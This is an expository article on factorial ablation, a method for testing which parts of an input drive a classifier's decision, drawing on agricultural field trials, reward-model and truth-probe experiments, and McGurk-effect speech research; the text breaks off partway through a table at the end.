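# Factorial ablation and incongruent inputs: finding which parts of an input drive a classifier's decision

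## What it means for parts of an input to act alone or jointly

Factorial ablation is a method for finding out which parts of an input drive a classifier's decision. A classifier is any system that sorts inputs into categories, or scores them so that someone else can sort them, such as a spam filter, a program that marks exam answers, or a neural network that names the emotion in a voice. Many classifiers receive inputs with distinguishable parts. The marking program receives a question and an answer, and the emotion network receives a tone of voice and some words. An experimenter prepares two or more versions of each part, combines every version of one with every version of the other, and compares the outputs. Some combinations conflict, such as a cheerful sentence in a miserable voice, and these are usually the informative ones.

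A *segment* is a part of an input that an experimenter can change or remove as a unit, such as the question in a question-answer pair. A *cue* is the information in a segment, or in a property such as the texture of an image, that bears on the decision. A segment's *levels* are the versions of it used in the experiment, and a *cell* is one combination of levels and its outputs. An input is *congruent* if its segments point to the same decision or belong together, and *incongruent* if they point to different decisions or do not belong together. *Ablation* means removing, blanking or suppressing a segment or cue to see how the output changes. A *factorial design* tests every combination of the chosen levels, and an *expanded factorial design* also presents each segment alone.

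### Four rules that agree on ordinary inputs

Suppose a classifier decides whether a product review is favourable. It receives the title (segment A) and the body (segment B), and each can be positive or negative. It might have learned any of these rules:

| Rule | A positive, B positive | A positive, B negative | A negative, B positive | A negative, B negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow A | approve | approve | reject | reject |
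| Follow B | approve | reject | approve | reject |
| Require both | approve | reject | reject | reject |
| Accept either | approve | approve | approve | reject |

All four rules approve a review when both segments are positive and reject it when both are negative, so congruent reviews cannot distinguish them. However many congruent reviews a classifier gets right, a tester still won't know whether the body ever made a difference. The rules differ on the two incongruent cells. Two cells with two possible outputs each allow four patterns, and each rule produces a different one. For example, a classifier that rejects both kinds of mixed review requires both segments to be positive, and one that approves only the mixed reviews with a positive title follows the title.

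Cues tend to agree in naturally occurring data, so the problem is easy to miss. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found it in truth probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and predict whether the model's answer is correct. Language models mostly endorse their own correct answers and reject their wrong ones, so a probe that separates correct from incorrect answers could be tracking either correctness or the model's judgement. Lu sorted existing answers by both, rather than constructing new ones, and examined the groups where the two conflict (correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed). Even a probe fitted on correctness labels alone followed the model's judgement in all eight tests of transfer between mathematics and film trivia, across four models. Lu kept only answers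 on which the model's judgement was confident, so the result describes only that subset.

### When only the match counts

In the review example each segment is good or bad news by itself. That changes when a program checks whether an answer fits its question. "Paris" is neither right nor wrong until there is a question for it to answer. A program that approves only matching pairs (1 for approve, 0 for reject) gives these outputs:

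| | "Paris" | "Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of France?" | 1 | 0 |
| "What is the capital of Japan?" | 0 | 1 |

Two quantities summarise a table like this. The *main effect* of a segment is the average change in output when that segment changes, taken over the levels of the others. The *interaction* is the extent to which one segment's effect depends on the level of another. Changing the question from Japan to France raises the output by 1 if the answer is "Paris" and lowers it by 1 if the answer is "Tokyo". These changes average to zero, so the question has no main effect. By the same calculation, neither does the answer. The question's effect reverses when the answer changes, so the program's behaviour is entirely interaction. The output depends on both segments, but someone who read only the main effects would conclude that neither matters.

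Interaction also distinguishes the "require both" review rule from "accept either". Under each rule, title and body both have a main effect of one half, but the interaction runs in opposite directions. A positive title helps only beside a positive body under "require both", and only beside a negative body under "accept either". "Follow A" and "follow B" have no interaction, a pattern statisticians call *additive*. Additivity is always relative to a stated output scale, since segments whose effects add up in probabilities may not do so in *log-odds* (the logarithm of the probability of a decision divided by the probability of its alternative).

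### The agricultural origin of the design

These ideas come from field trials of fertilizer. Yates (1937), in *The design and analysis of factorial experiments*, defined factorial experiments as those that include all combinations of several sets of treatments. The agricultural station at Rothamsted in England was using this design in 1852, before it had that name. It laid out a barley field with mineral fertilizers in strips one way and nitrogen fertilizers in strips the other, so that every mineral treatment was combined with every nitrogen treatment. Many later trials went back to a few hand-picked comparisons. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, objected to the maxim behind them, that an experimenter should ask nature one question at a time. Fisher thought that nature would often refuse to answer a single question until the experimenter had raised another topic.

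In *Complex Experiments*, Yates (1935) worked through the arithmetic for a trial with peas. Total yields over six plots were 317.3 pounds with no fertilizer, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen added 47.8 pounds without potash and 19.6 with it. The main effect of nitrogen is the mean of these figures, 33.7, and the interaction, which Yates took as half the difference between them, is −14.1. An experimenter who tested nitrogen only on plots with potash would have thought its effect trivial, which Yates called a serious error if the interaction was real. The interaction was not statistically significant in this trial, and Yates recommended using the average effects as the best estimates until more trials were done.

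Two of Yates's cautions also apply to classifiers. First, additivity is an assumption that the statistician provisionally imposes on the data because it is convenient and often fits. Second, as Yates cautioned in *A Fresh Look at the Basic Principles of the Design and Analysis*, an average effect is an average over the levels that the experimenter included. For example, for the review classifier that requires both segments to be positive, the main effect of the title is one half when the experiment includes one positive and one negative body. Adding a second negative body lowers it to one third, though the classifier is the same.

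### Deleting a segment and replacing it

In the pea trial, "no potash" was an ordinary condition for a field, but a missing segment may be a very odd input for a classifier, which makes ablation harder to interpret. We can test whether the question matters to an answer-marking program by deleting it or by swapping in a question from a different example, the *donor*. A swap supplies contrary evidence, but deletion supplies none, so the output then depends on how the classifier treats a blank. For example, suppose the review classifier that requires both segments is given a positive title with no body. It rejects the review if it treats the blank as a negative body, and approves it if it checks only the segments that are present. These two versions of the classifier behave identically on every complete review.

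Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tried both interventions on reward models, which score a language model's responses. In one of their tests a small language model wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem and a reward model picked the best. Average accuracy over four benchmarks came out as follows:

| What the reward model received | Accuracy (%) |
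|---|---|
| Question and solutions | 35.2 |
| Solutions only | 32.2 |
| Solutions with a question from another problem | 24.0 |
| No reward model (baseline) | 24.8 |

Deleting the question lowered accuracy by 3 points, and replacing it with a wrong one lowered accuracy by 11, more than the reward model had contributed in total. The model must have used the question, because a wrong question could not have misled a model that ignored it. The deletion result alone would suggest that the question hardly matters, and Xu and colleagues do argue that these models check a solution's coherence more than they comprehend the problem. The gap between deletion and replacement varies a good deal between models. When a different reward model, with 1.5 billion parameters, chose among eight solutions written by a stronger model, accuracy was 66.2% with the question, 66.0% without it and 65.2% with the wrong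 one.

Part of the explanation may be that deleting a segment does not always delete its cue. A worked solution often repeats the numbers in the problem, so the answer still contains much of the question. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) report a compatible result in *Poolwise*. When they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond," the scores still clustered substantially by original prompt, even though the reward models no longer received it. Responses to one prompt also share a topic and perhaps a typical length, so the clustering does not show that the models were reconstructing the prompt. Their protocol measures the effect of the generic instruction separately from that of a wrong prompt. It also divides wrong prompts into unrelated prompts, prompts with similar wording, and related tasks that ask for something else, because a scorer might penalise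 a gross mismatch but not a subtle one.

A blank can also push the decision toward a particular class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe an image classifier that correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor". When they blacked out regions unrelated to the tumor, the label flipped to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. They call this systematic distortion missingness bias. Researchers can measure it by blanking features at random across many inputs and comparing how often the classifier chooses each class with and without the blanking. If blanking were neutral, the frequencies would match. *What is Missing?* (2026) examines neurons that respond to the absence of a concept. In a network with such neurons, an empty region may itself count as evidence, which is another reason to distrust blanks.

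Replacing a segment avoids leaving a blank, but it measures the effect of substituting a particular donor, not the effect of removing the original. The donor can differ from the original in length, style or difficulty as well as in the cue under study.

### Three meanings of "contributes"

The claim that a segment contributes to a decision can mean three things, each measured differently. The segment may be sufficient on its own, which an experimenter tests by withholding everything else or by building a *partial-input baseline*, a classifier trained or tested on only some of the segments. The segment may change the output on average, which is its main effect. Or it may matter only in combination with another segment, which appears as an interaction without a main effect.

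The readings lead to different conclusions even in the toy examples. Under "require both", a positive title has a main effect, but it secures approval only if the body is positive too. Under "accept either", a positive title is enough whatever the body contains, but deleting it from a wholly positive review changes nothing, because the body is also enough. The question in the capital-cities example has no main effect, yet no answer can pass without the right question.

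Published explanation methods differ in the same way. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) classifies more than twenty of them, partly by how they summarise a feature's influence. Some remove one feature from the complete input, and some include one feature alone. Others, such as those built on the Shapley value from game theory, average the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the rest. People call all of the resulting numbers "importance", but there is no reason to expect them to agree when features interact.

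Ablation studies that vary one component at a time can similarly miss joint effects. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests four aids for a coding agent and points out that if two of them help only together, no single-component ablation will reveal it. Adding either to a bare system does nothing, while removing either from the full system eliminates the whole benefit, so each looks solely responsible. A full factorial design would expose the joint effect but would require sixteen cells. The study ran a selected half of them, plus three extra configurations.

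Mixing the meanings in one calculation causes errors that are harder to notice. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of the medical literature, avoids this by giving the effect of a treatment at each level of the other treatment its own symbol, distinct from the main effect. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines a main effect as an average influence, but then calculates a three-way interaction by subtracting from the combined result the main effects of three prompt features "measured in isolation". Effects measured in isolation are not averages, and subtracting them leaves every pairwise interaction combined with the three-way one. Using averages would not fix the formula in the two-factor case, because the two main effects in any two-by-two table add up to the gain from applying both factors,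 so the calculated interaction would always be zero. For the peas, the main effects of nitrogen and potash are 33.7 and −23.9, which add up to 9.8, exactly the gain from applying both.

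## How speech researchers crossed what listeners hear and see

Much of the method for testing conflicting inputs comes from research on how people understand speech. A talker supplies two segments at once, a voice and a moving face, and an experimenter can pair any voice with any face by editing film. The listener is the classifier and decides which syllable the talker said. Psychologists began with one conflict between voice and face, then crossed many versions of each, and then argued for decades over which mathematical rule describes the results.

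### The McGurk effect

In 1975 Harry McGurk and John MacDonald, psychologists at the University of Surrey, wanted films of mismatched speech to show to infants. MacDonald (2017), in *Hearing Lips and Seeing Voices*, recalls that a technician dubbed a woman's voice repeating one syllable onto film of her repeating another. The two psychologists expected the result to look like a badly dubbed movie, but they heard the wrong syllables. They suspected a recording error until McGurk listened with his eyes closed and found that the soundtrack was correct.

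McGurk and MacDonald (1976), in *Hearing lips and seeing voices*, found that adults who heard "ba" while watching lip movements for "ga" reported "da", which matched neither the voice nor the lips. When the voice was "ga" and the lips were "ba", a majority reported "bagba" or "gaba". Psychologists call this the McGurk effect. The same people identified the syllables accurately from the soundtrack alone and from the unaltered film. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A deep neural network model of audiovisual speech recognition*, have since tested a neural network with mismatched voices and lips.

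Illusory response rates in the original study ranged from about 50% in children to 98% in adults. Later experiments have produced much lower rates, between 18% and 81% according to *A causal inference explanation for enhancement of multisensory integration by co-articulation*. Nobody can rerun the original test because the tapes are lost. The 1976 film repeated each syllable without a break ("baba"), whereas most later studies used single syllables. Repetition roughly triples an average person's probability of experiencing the illusion, which explains a good part of the gap. The rate measured on a conflicting pair therefore depends heavily on how the experimenter made the pair.

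### The expanded factorial design

The McGurk effect shows that the face influences what people report, since the soundtrack is the same whether their eyes are open or closed, but it doesn't show how the influence works. Dominic Massaro, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, has long objected to research that stops at the illusion. In *The McGurk Effect* (2017), he compares such research to the forty years that scientists spent on Piltdown Man, a forged fossil.

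Suppose a listener hears "ba", sees "ga" and reports "ba". The listener may hear "ba" too clearly for any face to change it, may lip-read poorly, or may lip-read well but not combine what they see with what they hear. A single response rate can't distinguish between these explanations. Massaro gives the example of a brain-imaging study in which Nath and Beauchamp (2012) sorted 14 people into perceivers and non-perceivers of the illusion. The two groups could differ in lip-reading skill as easily as in how they combine the senses.

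Massaro's alternative is the expanded factorial design. He had advocated factorial experiments on speech since the 1970s, when most researchers varied one acoustic cue at a time, like the agricultural experimenters Fisher criticised. In Massaro's main data set, the voice has five levels, running in steps from "ba" to "da", and the face has five corresponding levels. Crossing them gives 25 conditions, and adding five voice-only and five face-only conditions brings the total to 35. Each of 82 people judged every condition 24 times, which makes 840 judgements per person and 68,880 altogether.

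The intermediate levels, such as a voice halfway between "ba" and "da", show how much the face matters when the voice is ambiguous. The single-channel conditions measure how well each person hears and lip-reads, which can help explain a small effect of the face.

These measurements let Massaro reconsider some claims based on the illusion alone. Earlier studies had found that the face had little effect on Japanese listeners, and some investigators speculated that Japanese people avoid looking directly at a talker out of politeness. Massaro's group tested native speakers of English, Japanese and Spanish with the five-by-five design and found that the face influenced all three groups in a very similar pattern. Massaro attributes the earlier result to the set of consonants in Japanese.

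He also tested whether the 82 listeners were of two kinds. For each person, he compared a model in which the listener combines voice and face with one in which the listener uses only one of them on any trial. Any listeners who never combined the two should have formed a separate group that the second model fitted better. No such group appeared, and the combining model had a fairly consistent advantage.

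### The fuzzy logical model of perception

The combining model in that comparison was the fuzzy logical model of perception, which Massaro and Gregg Oden applied to speech in the 1970s. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to a degree, from 0 (false) to 1 (true), with 0.5 as neutral. The model assumes that listeners judge how well the voice supports each possible syllable and, separately, how well the face does. It assumes they then multiply the two values for each syllable and choose each syllable with a probability proportional to its product.

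The formula is simple when the only possible answers are "ba" and "da". Let *a* be the degree to which the voice supports "da", and *v* the degree to which the face does. The support for "ba" is then 1 − *a* from the voice and 1 − *v* from the face. Multiplying gives *av* for "da" and (1 − *a*)(1 − *v*) for "ba", and the probability of answering "da" is its share of the total:

P = *av* / [*av* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *v*)]

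If the face is missing, the formula reduces to *a* / [*a* + (1 − *a*)], which equals *a*. So the proportion of "da" answers to a voice alone directly estimates *a*, and the proportion for a face alone estimates *v*.

Dividing P by 1 − P cancels the denominator and leaves the odds of a "da" answer:

P / (1 − P) = [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × [*v* / (1 − *v*)]

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

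log-odds of "da" = log[*a* / (1 − *a*)] + log[*v* / (1 − *v*)]

The model is therefore additive in log-odds. *Fuzzy Logic and the Rasch Model* connects the same formula with the Rasch model of test scores, in which a person's ability and a question's difficulty combine additively in log-odds. Bayes' rule also gives this formula for two independent pieces of evidence when both answers are equally likely beforehand, so Massaro describes the combination as optimal.

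The same model is not additive in probabilities. Changing the face from *v* = 0.1 to *v* = 0.9 raises the probability of "da" by 0.80 if the voice is ambiguous (*a* = 0.5), by 0.49 if *a* = 0.9, and by only 0.08 if *a* = 0.99.

The obvious rival to multiplication is averaging. The two rules compare as follows when the average gives equal weight to voice and face:

| Support for "da" from the voice | Support for "da" from the face | Fuzzy logical model | Averaging |
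|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the top row, each segment gives odds of 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 81 to 1 and the probability is 81/82, or about 0.99. The average stays at 0.9 because an average can't exceed its largest input. In the middle row, the face is uninformative, so including it doesn't change the result of multiplication, but it does weaken the evidence from the voice when the two are averaged.

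The two rules make identical predictions in the bottom row, the only incongruent one. Incongruent inputs are the right test of which segment a classifier follows, but they may be useless for finding out how it combines segments. The middle row is the most practical one for telling the rules apart. In 24 trials, they predict about 22 and 17 "da" answers there, compared with about 24 and 22 in the top row, where chance could easily hide the difference.

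The single-channel conditions matter because crossed cells alone often cannot rule out a model with adjustable parameters. Suppose we double the odds of "da" that the fuzzy logical model assigns to every voice and halve the odds it assigns to every face. Its predictions for all 25 crossed cells stay the same, so those cells cannot determine what the voice contributes by itself. But its predictions for the voice alone change. For a voice that listeners call "da" half the time, the model would now predict "da" two-thirds of the time.

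Averaging models can also explain the same responses in more than one way. If the face shifts responses by 0.2, it could be a weak cue with a large weight (*v* runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and the weight is one half) or a strong cue with a small weight (*v* runs from 0.1 to 0.9 and the weight is one quarter). Asking people to lip-read without sound distinguishes these two cases. In the two-answer version of the five-by-five experiment, the fuzzy logical model uses ten parameters, five for the voice and five for the face, to fit 35 response rates.

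### Upside-down faces

Massaro and Cohen (1996), in *Perceiving speech from inverted faces*, used the expanded design to settle why the McGurk effect is weaker when the face is upside down. Several teams had found this weakening, and one researcher concluded that inversion interferes with the integration of voice and face. But the effect would also weaken if an inverted mouth were harder to read, so the McGurk effect alone could not distinguish between the two explanations.

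The experiment crossed four recorded syllables ("ba", "va", "tha" and "da") with four computer-animated faces saying the same syllables, shown upright or inverted. Massaro and Cohen added four voice-only and eight face-only conditions to these 32 combinations, for a total of 44. Twenty students judged each condition 20 times, with upright and inverted faces in random order. Students could answer with one of the four consonants or any pair of them, such as "bd". For the analysis, Massaro and Cohen kept the 11 most common answers and put the rest in a twelfth category, so each model had to predict 528 response proportions per person.

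They fitted four models to each person's results:

- The *fuzzy logical model* multiplies the support for each of the 12 answers and divides by the total.
- The *additive model* takes a weighted average of voice and face. It makes the same predictions as a theory in which people follow the voice on some trials and the face on the others, because response proportions alone cannot distinguish averaging from switching.
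- In the *auditory dominance model* people turn to the face only when they have failed to identify the voice.
- The *prelabelling model*, which Louis Braida proposed in 1991, treats each syllable as a point in a space with several dimensions. Random noise moves the point on each trial, and the listener picks the answer whose ideal location is nearest.

All four models allowed inverted and upright faces to provide different information and had almost the same number of adjustable parameters. The error below is the root mean square difference between predicted and observed proportions, averaged over the 20 people.

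| Model | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy logical | 144 | 0.018 |
| Prelabelling | 144 | 0.026 |
| Auditory dominance | 143 | 0.074 |
| Additive | 145 | 0.080 |

The evidence against auditory dominance can be seen without fitting a model. Listeners correctly identified the voice saying "da" on 398 of 400 trials when they heard it alone, but only 87% of the time when the face said something else. Conflicting faces influenced even three participants who identified all four voices almost perfectly, so people evidently use the face even when they don't need it.

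Inverting the face made lip-reading harder. Accuracy for faces without voices fell from 84% to 73%, entirely because of "va" and "tha". Recognizing these syllables depends on seeing which lip and which teeth are visible, which is harder when the face is upside down, while an open or closed mouth looks much the same either way up. The loss carried over to mismatched faces and voices. A "va" face with a "ba" voice produced 81% "va" answers when upright and 51% when inverted.

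Massaro and Cohen then asked whether the multiplication rule still held for inverted faces. The model using this rule had an error of 0.0158 for upright faces and 0.0187 for inverted ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they forced the model to treat upright and inverted faces as equally informative, the error rose to 0.041. They concluded that inverting a face changes the visual information but not how people combine it with the voice.

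That reading is reasonable, but one half of it is better supported than the other. The face-only conditions directly show the change in visual information. The claim that combination stays the same rests on a test of 20 people that found no significant difference but came fairly close to the usual threshold (F = 3.38, p ≈ 0.08). The fits are also much stronger evidence against addition and auditory dominance than for multiplication over the prelabelling model, whose error was only slightly larger.

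### Whether the voice and face share a source

All these models except auditory dominance assume that the listener uses both segments. In a crowded room that would be a mistake, because the voice and the face may belong to different people. Magnotti and Beauchamp (2017), in *A Causal Inference Model Explains Perception of the McGurk Effect*, propose that the brain estimates how likely the voice and face are to come from the same talker, and combines them accordingly. They call this step causal inference.

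They wanted to explain why a "ba" voice with a "ga" face often produces "da" while the reverse pairing hardly ever does. Their model places "ba", "da" and "ga" in a space with one auditory and one visual dimension, with "da" between the others. On each trial it goes through these steps:

1. It draws a point for the voice and a point for the face, each with random noise.
2. It combines the two points, giving more weight to the more reliable source on each dimension.
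3. It calculates the probability *p* that there is one talker, starting from even odds and comparing how well the combined point fits matching and mismatching syllables.
4. It takes a weighted average, *p* × (combined point) + (1 − *p*) × (voice point), and chooses the most likely syllable.

Magnotti and Beauchamp compared this model with an otherwise identical one that always assumes a single talker. They recruited 60 people online, who judged all nine pairings of the three syllables ten times each. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the voice:

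| Voice and face | People | With causal inference | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ba" voice, "ga" face | 57% | 51% | under 1% |
| "ga" voice, "ba" face | 96% | 97% | under 1% |

Without causal inference, the model predicts "da" for both pairings more than 99% of the time. Across all six incongruent pairings, the model's predictions correlated with human answers at 0.95 with causal inference and 0.21 without it.

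Massaro objects that this explanation assumes as much as it predicts. If the modeller can choose the probability of a single talker separately for each pairing, then setting it at 51% for one and 3% for the other just restates the result. He argues that nine cells are too few, and that the three congruent ones carry little information because their accuracy is close to perfect. He also notes that participants could answer only "ba", "da" (or "tha") and "ga". This last objection has some merit, because "bagba" and "gaba" were the majority answers to the reverse pairing in 1976, and participants in the newer experiment could not give them.

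Some of the criticism does not apply to the published model, which calculates the probability for each pairing from the positions of the points instead of using a separately chosen one. Massaro also describes a model in which listeners combine voice and face on some trials and use the voice alone on others, and he suggests looking for the two kinds of trial in people's reaction times. Magnotti and Beauchamp's model averages the two possibilities within every trial, so it doesn't predict two kinds. They mention switching from trial to trial as an alternative, and say that distinguishing it from averaging would take a far larger set of stimuli.

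The more serious gap is the lack of single-channel conditions. Magnotti and Beauchamp set the syllable positions and the noise level by hand, from earlier research and plausible defaults. This protects them from the charge of tuning the model to the data, but they have no measurement of how well these listeners heard the voice or read the lips. They also did not test Massaro's fuzzy logical model on their data, so they showed that causal inference improves their own model but not that his fails.

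The illusion becomes less frequent as the delay between voice and face grows, which fits the idea that people judge whether the two belong together. But people still experience it when a male voice accompanies a female face, a mismatch they readily notice. Magnotti and Beauchamp reply that people still give the combined signal some weight when a single talker is improbable, and that close timing between voice and face may outweigh a mismatch in gender.

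### Letting listeners report a mismatch

Most of these experiments required people to name a syllable, whatever they perceived. If a listener answers "ba" to a "ba" voice paired with a "ga" face, the experimenter can't tell whether the listener perceived a single talker saying "ba" or noticed the mismatch and reported the voice. The same ambiguity arises with a classifier that must always output one of its labels.

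In *Perception of incongruent audiovisual English consonants*, Lalonde and Werner (2019) let participants report that the voice and face did not match. They crossed 23 English consonants in the voice with the same 23 in the face, which gives 529 pairings, and repeated each pairing five times with each of three vowels. Each of the nine adult participants judged all 7,935 of these syllables, as well as voices alone, faces alone and matching pairs, over about 16 hours. Lalonde and Werner excluded one participant's crossed data because that person seemed to be reporting what they heard instead of what they perceived.

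The answers to incongruent pairs were as follows:

| Answer | Share of incongruent trials |
|---|---|
| Voice and face do not match | 59.0% |
| The syllable in the voice | 33.7% |
| The syllable in the face | 1.1% |
| Something else | 6.1% |

Fusions like "da", the effect that made the field famous, belong in the last row, so they are rare in this larger sample of conflicts. People reported a mismatch more than three times as often when the two consonants looked different on the lips as when they looked alike. They also noticed mismatches more often when the face was easy to lip-read.

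Lalonde and Werner give several reasons why 59% may be too high for ordinary listening. Offering a mismatch option may have encouraged people to search for mismatches, and incongruent pairs outnumbered congruent ones by 22 to 1. Participants even reported a mismatch on about 4% of the congruent trials in the mixture. The voice came through an earphone in the right ear while the face was on a screen in front, which may have made the two seem less connected. Two of the eight people reported far fewer mismatches than the others. The exact percentage is therefore unreliable, but it is hard to dismiss the finding that listeners often recognise a conflict and decline to combine the voice and the face. A model that must produce a syllable on every trial cannot represent that response.

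### The 0/0 problem

The most damaging criticism of the fuzzy logical model is that it can fit almost any result when voice and face clearly conflict. Suppose the voice is an unmistakable "da" (*a* = 0.999) and the face an unmistakable "ba". Small changes in the face's support for "da" then have enormous effects:

| Support for "da" from the face | Predicted "da" answers to the face alone | Predicted "da" answers to the conflict |
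|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 9% |

A listener with any of these values would most likely never answer "da" in 24 face-only trials, so the single-channel data are consistent with all of them. The modeller can pick whichever value gives the desired prediction when the sound and face conflict. In the limit, where *a* is 1 and *v* is 0, both products are zero and the formula becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

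Schwartz (2003), in *Why the FLMP should not be applied to McGurk data*, calls this the "0/0 trick" and confirms that it lets the model fit random data in the conflicting conditions. He proposes judging models by their overall likelihood instead of their best fit. This Bayesian method measures how well a model predicts the data across the whole range of parameter values, so a model that fits well only at a few finely tuned values scores lower. Schwartz concludes that researchers can soundly use the fuzzy logical model if they avoid McGurk-type conflicts.

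The problem is relevant to the experiment with inverted faces, where 24 of the 32 crossed cells paired different syllables. The rival models had no equivalent trick, so they were less flexible despite having the same number of parameters. Still, many of those conflicts were not clear-cut. Listeners identified the "ba" voice correctly only 66% of the time and the "va" voice 74% of the time, so their support for the other syllables was well above zero and could be estimated from the single-channel data.

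Lalonde and Werner took each person's answers to voices alone and faces alone as the degrees of support, and fitted no parameters. In the undefined case, where the total is zero because no syllable has support from both the voice and the face, they set the model's answer to "mismatch". With this rule, the model predicted answers to incongruent pairs about as accurately as answers to congruent ones (errors of 0.149 and 0.156). These errors are much larger than the 0.018 in the inverted-face experiment, but the model was not fitted to the crossed data.

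The model's count of mismatches was about 28% too high. Some of the excess may come from the small number of single-channel trials. Each participant identified each syllable only six times per channel, and a person who makes a particular confusion 5% of the time has a 74% chance of never making it in six trials. The model then assigns that confusion zero support when it should have a little.

In response to the charge that the fuzzy logical model is too flexible, *Model Selection in AVSP* (Massaro, 2003) reports that several methods of comparing models favour it, so its success is not an artefact of how fit is measured. Massaro also argues that the classic McGurk test cannot distinguish between competing explanations, so researchers should not limit themselves to it.

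Some later comparisons have counted against Massaro's fuzzy logical model. *Ordinal models of audiovisual speech perception* describes models that arrange the possible syllables in a fixed order, so that neighbouring syllables are easier to confuse. The fuzzy logical model generally fitted the data better. But when the researchers fitted the models to part of the data and tested them on the rest, the ordinal models predicted better, which usually indicates that the fuzzy logical model's closer fit came from its extra flexibility. In *A reanalysis of McGurk data*, Schwartz (2010) added weights for the voice and the face, set separately for each listener, to Massaro's model and compared the versions using a Bayesian criterion. He concluded that people differ in how they combine the two, which contradicts Massaro's view that they differ only in the information they start with.

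The dispute over the model has done little to undermine the design. Schwartz wants modellers to avoid cells in which two unmistakable segments conflict, and Massaro thinks little can be learned from such cells alone. But only two of the 25 crossed cells in the five-by-five experiment pair the clearest "ba" with the clearest "da". The other 23 include congruent pairs, ambiguous voices and ambiguous faces.

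## Building the set of crossed inputs

A factorial test can be computed from any table of numbers, even one whose differences come mostly from poor editing. Suppose an experimenter splices a sad voice onto cheerful words but leaves the cheerful voice in its original recording. The classifier may respond to the splice, and this will appear as a main effect of tone. Most of the work is therefore done before running the classifier, in building cells that differ only in the segments under study.

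### The decision, the rivals and the boundaries

The experimenter first writes down the decision and the possible explanations for it. For the review classifier, the decision is "approve" or "reject", and the explanations are the four rules: follow the title, follow the body, require both, or accept either. The experimenter then writes down what each rule predicts in each planned cell. If two rules predict the same result in every cell, the design needs another cell where they differ, just as speech researchers needed ambiguous faces to tell multiplication from averaging.

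Then the experimenter marks where each segment begins and ends. A good boundary keeps the whole cue within one segment. If the body of a review opens with "As the title says, a waste of money", replacing the title will not remove the cue, because the body repeats it.

Some leaks are less obvious. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) divided photographs from nine classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, into a foreground object and a background. To make background-only pictures, they cut out a rectangle around the object and filled it with a repeated strip of the surroundings. A network trained only on foreground objects still classified about 23% of these pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, apparently because the size of the rectangle was a clue to what had been in it. They avoided filling the hole with a generative model because it might learn that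 a gap in a flower usually contains an insect and add one.

### Levels and donors

Two clear levels per segment are enough to find out which segment prevails in a conflict, but finding out how the classifier combines them also takes intermediate levels. In *Statistical learning across passive listening adjusts perceptual weights of speech input dimensions*, the researchers made a seven-by-seven grid of syllables running from "beer" to "pier". The syllables varied in the delay before the vocal cords start vibrating (0 to 30 milliseconds) and the pitch at the start of the vowel (200 to 320 hertz). The researchers built the steps from natural recordings and equalised the loudness of all 49 sounds.

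The choice of levels can decide which segment seems to dominate. *Understanding audiovisual affective processing* (Gao, Green and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people name the emotion in a mismatched face and voice. In one, people mostly followed the face until the experimenters degraded the picture, and then they followed the voice. In another series, people followed the face when anger conflicted with happiness, but the voice when anger conflicted with sadness. A finding that the face dominates therefore applies to the particular levels tested. An experimenter who wants a fair comparison should choose versions of the segments that the classifier identifies about equally well when each is presented alone.

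Each level also needs several donors. Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5% of foreground objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead. The most misleading insect backgrounds made it answer "insect" for up to 52% of non-insect objects. A test with one such donor would greatly exaggerate how much backgrounds usually matter. The remedy is to draw donors at random before seeing any outputs, use each donor in every cell that needs its level, and check whether the result holds when any one donor is left out.

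A single recording can sometimes supply the same segment to several cells. *Speech Rhythm Facilitates Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* recorded German sentences in four versions and used words from one version to replace the equivalent words in the others. This prevents accidental differences in pronunciation from being mistaken for effects of word order or rhythm. But the recording that supplies the others may itself be left unedited, so it needs a splice too, perhaps from a second take of the same words.

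After choosing the levels and donors, the experimenter generates every possible cell and discards failures. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, paired images with versions that lacked one visual cue. They excluded pairs in which the removal failed, altered the rest of the scene or left conspicuous traces, as well as pairs in which it barely changed the classifier's output. This last exclusion suited their aim of following an influential cue through the layers of a network, but in a test of whether the cue has any influence, it would guarantee a positive answer. Exclusions should depend only on the input, not on the classifier's output, and if an input fails in one cell, its counterparts in the other cells should also be excluded.

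### Checking each segment alone

Before interpreting results from the crossed cells, the experimenter presents each segment alone, as Massaro did with voices and faces. If the classifier cannot recognise a segment alone, crossed inputs containing that segment do not test how it handles a conflict.

The single-segment results also show how much a conflict lowers accuracy. Gao and colleagues point out that comparing congruent with incongruent inputs cannot separate the benefit of agreement from the harm of disagreement. Suppose a classifier names the emotion in a voice correctly 90% of the time with a matching face and 60% of the time with a conflicting one. If it scores 88% on the voice alone, the conflicting face lowers accuracy by 28 points and the matching face raises it by only 2. If it scores 62% on the voice alone, most of the 30-point gap comes from the matching face instead.

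This check needs adapting when the classifier decides whether segments match, as with the capital cities. The experimenter can instead confirm that the classifier accepts intact matching pairs and can answer a simpler question about each segment, such as what it is about.

### Four replacements for a segment

Testing a segment alone means doing something with the other one, and there are four common choices. They answer different questions, shown here for a positive review title:

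| Replacement | Example | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | No title | What does the classifier do without this segment? | The blank may act as a cue |
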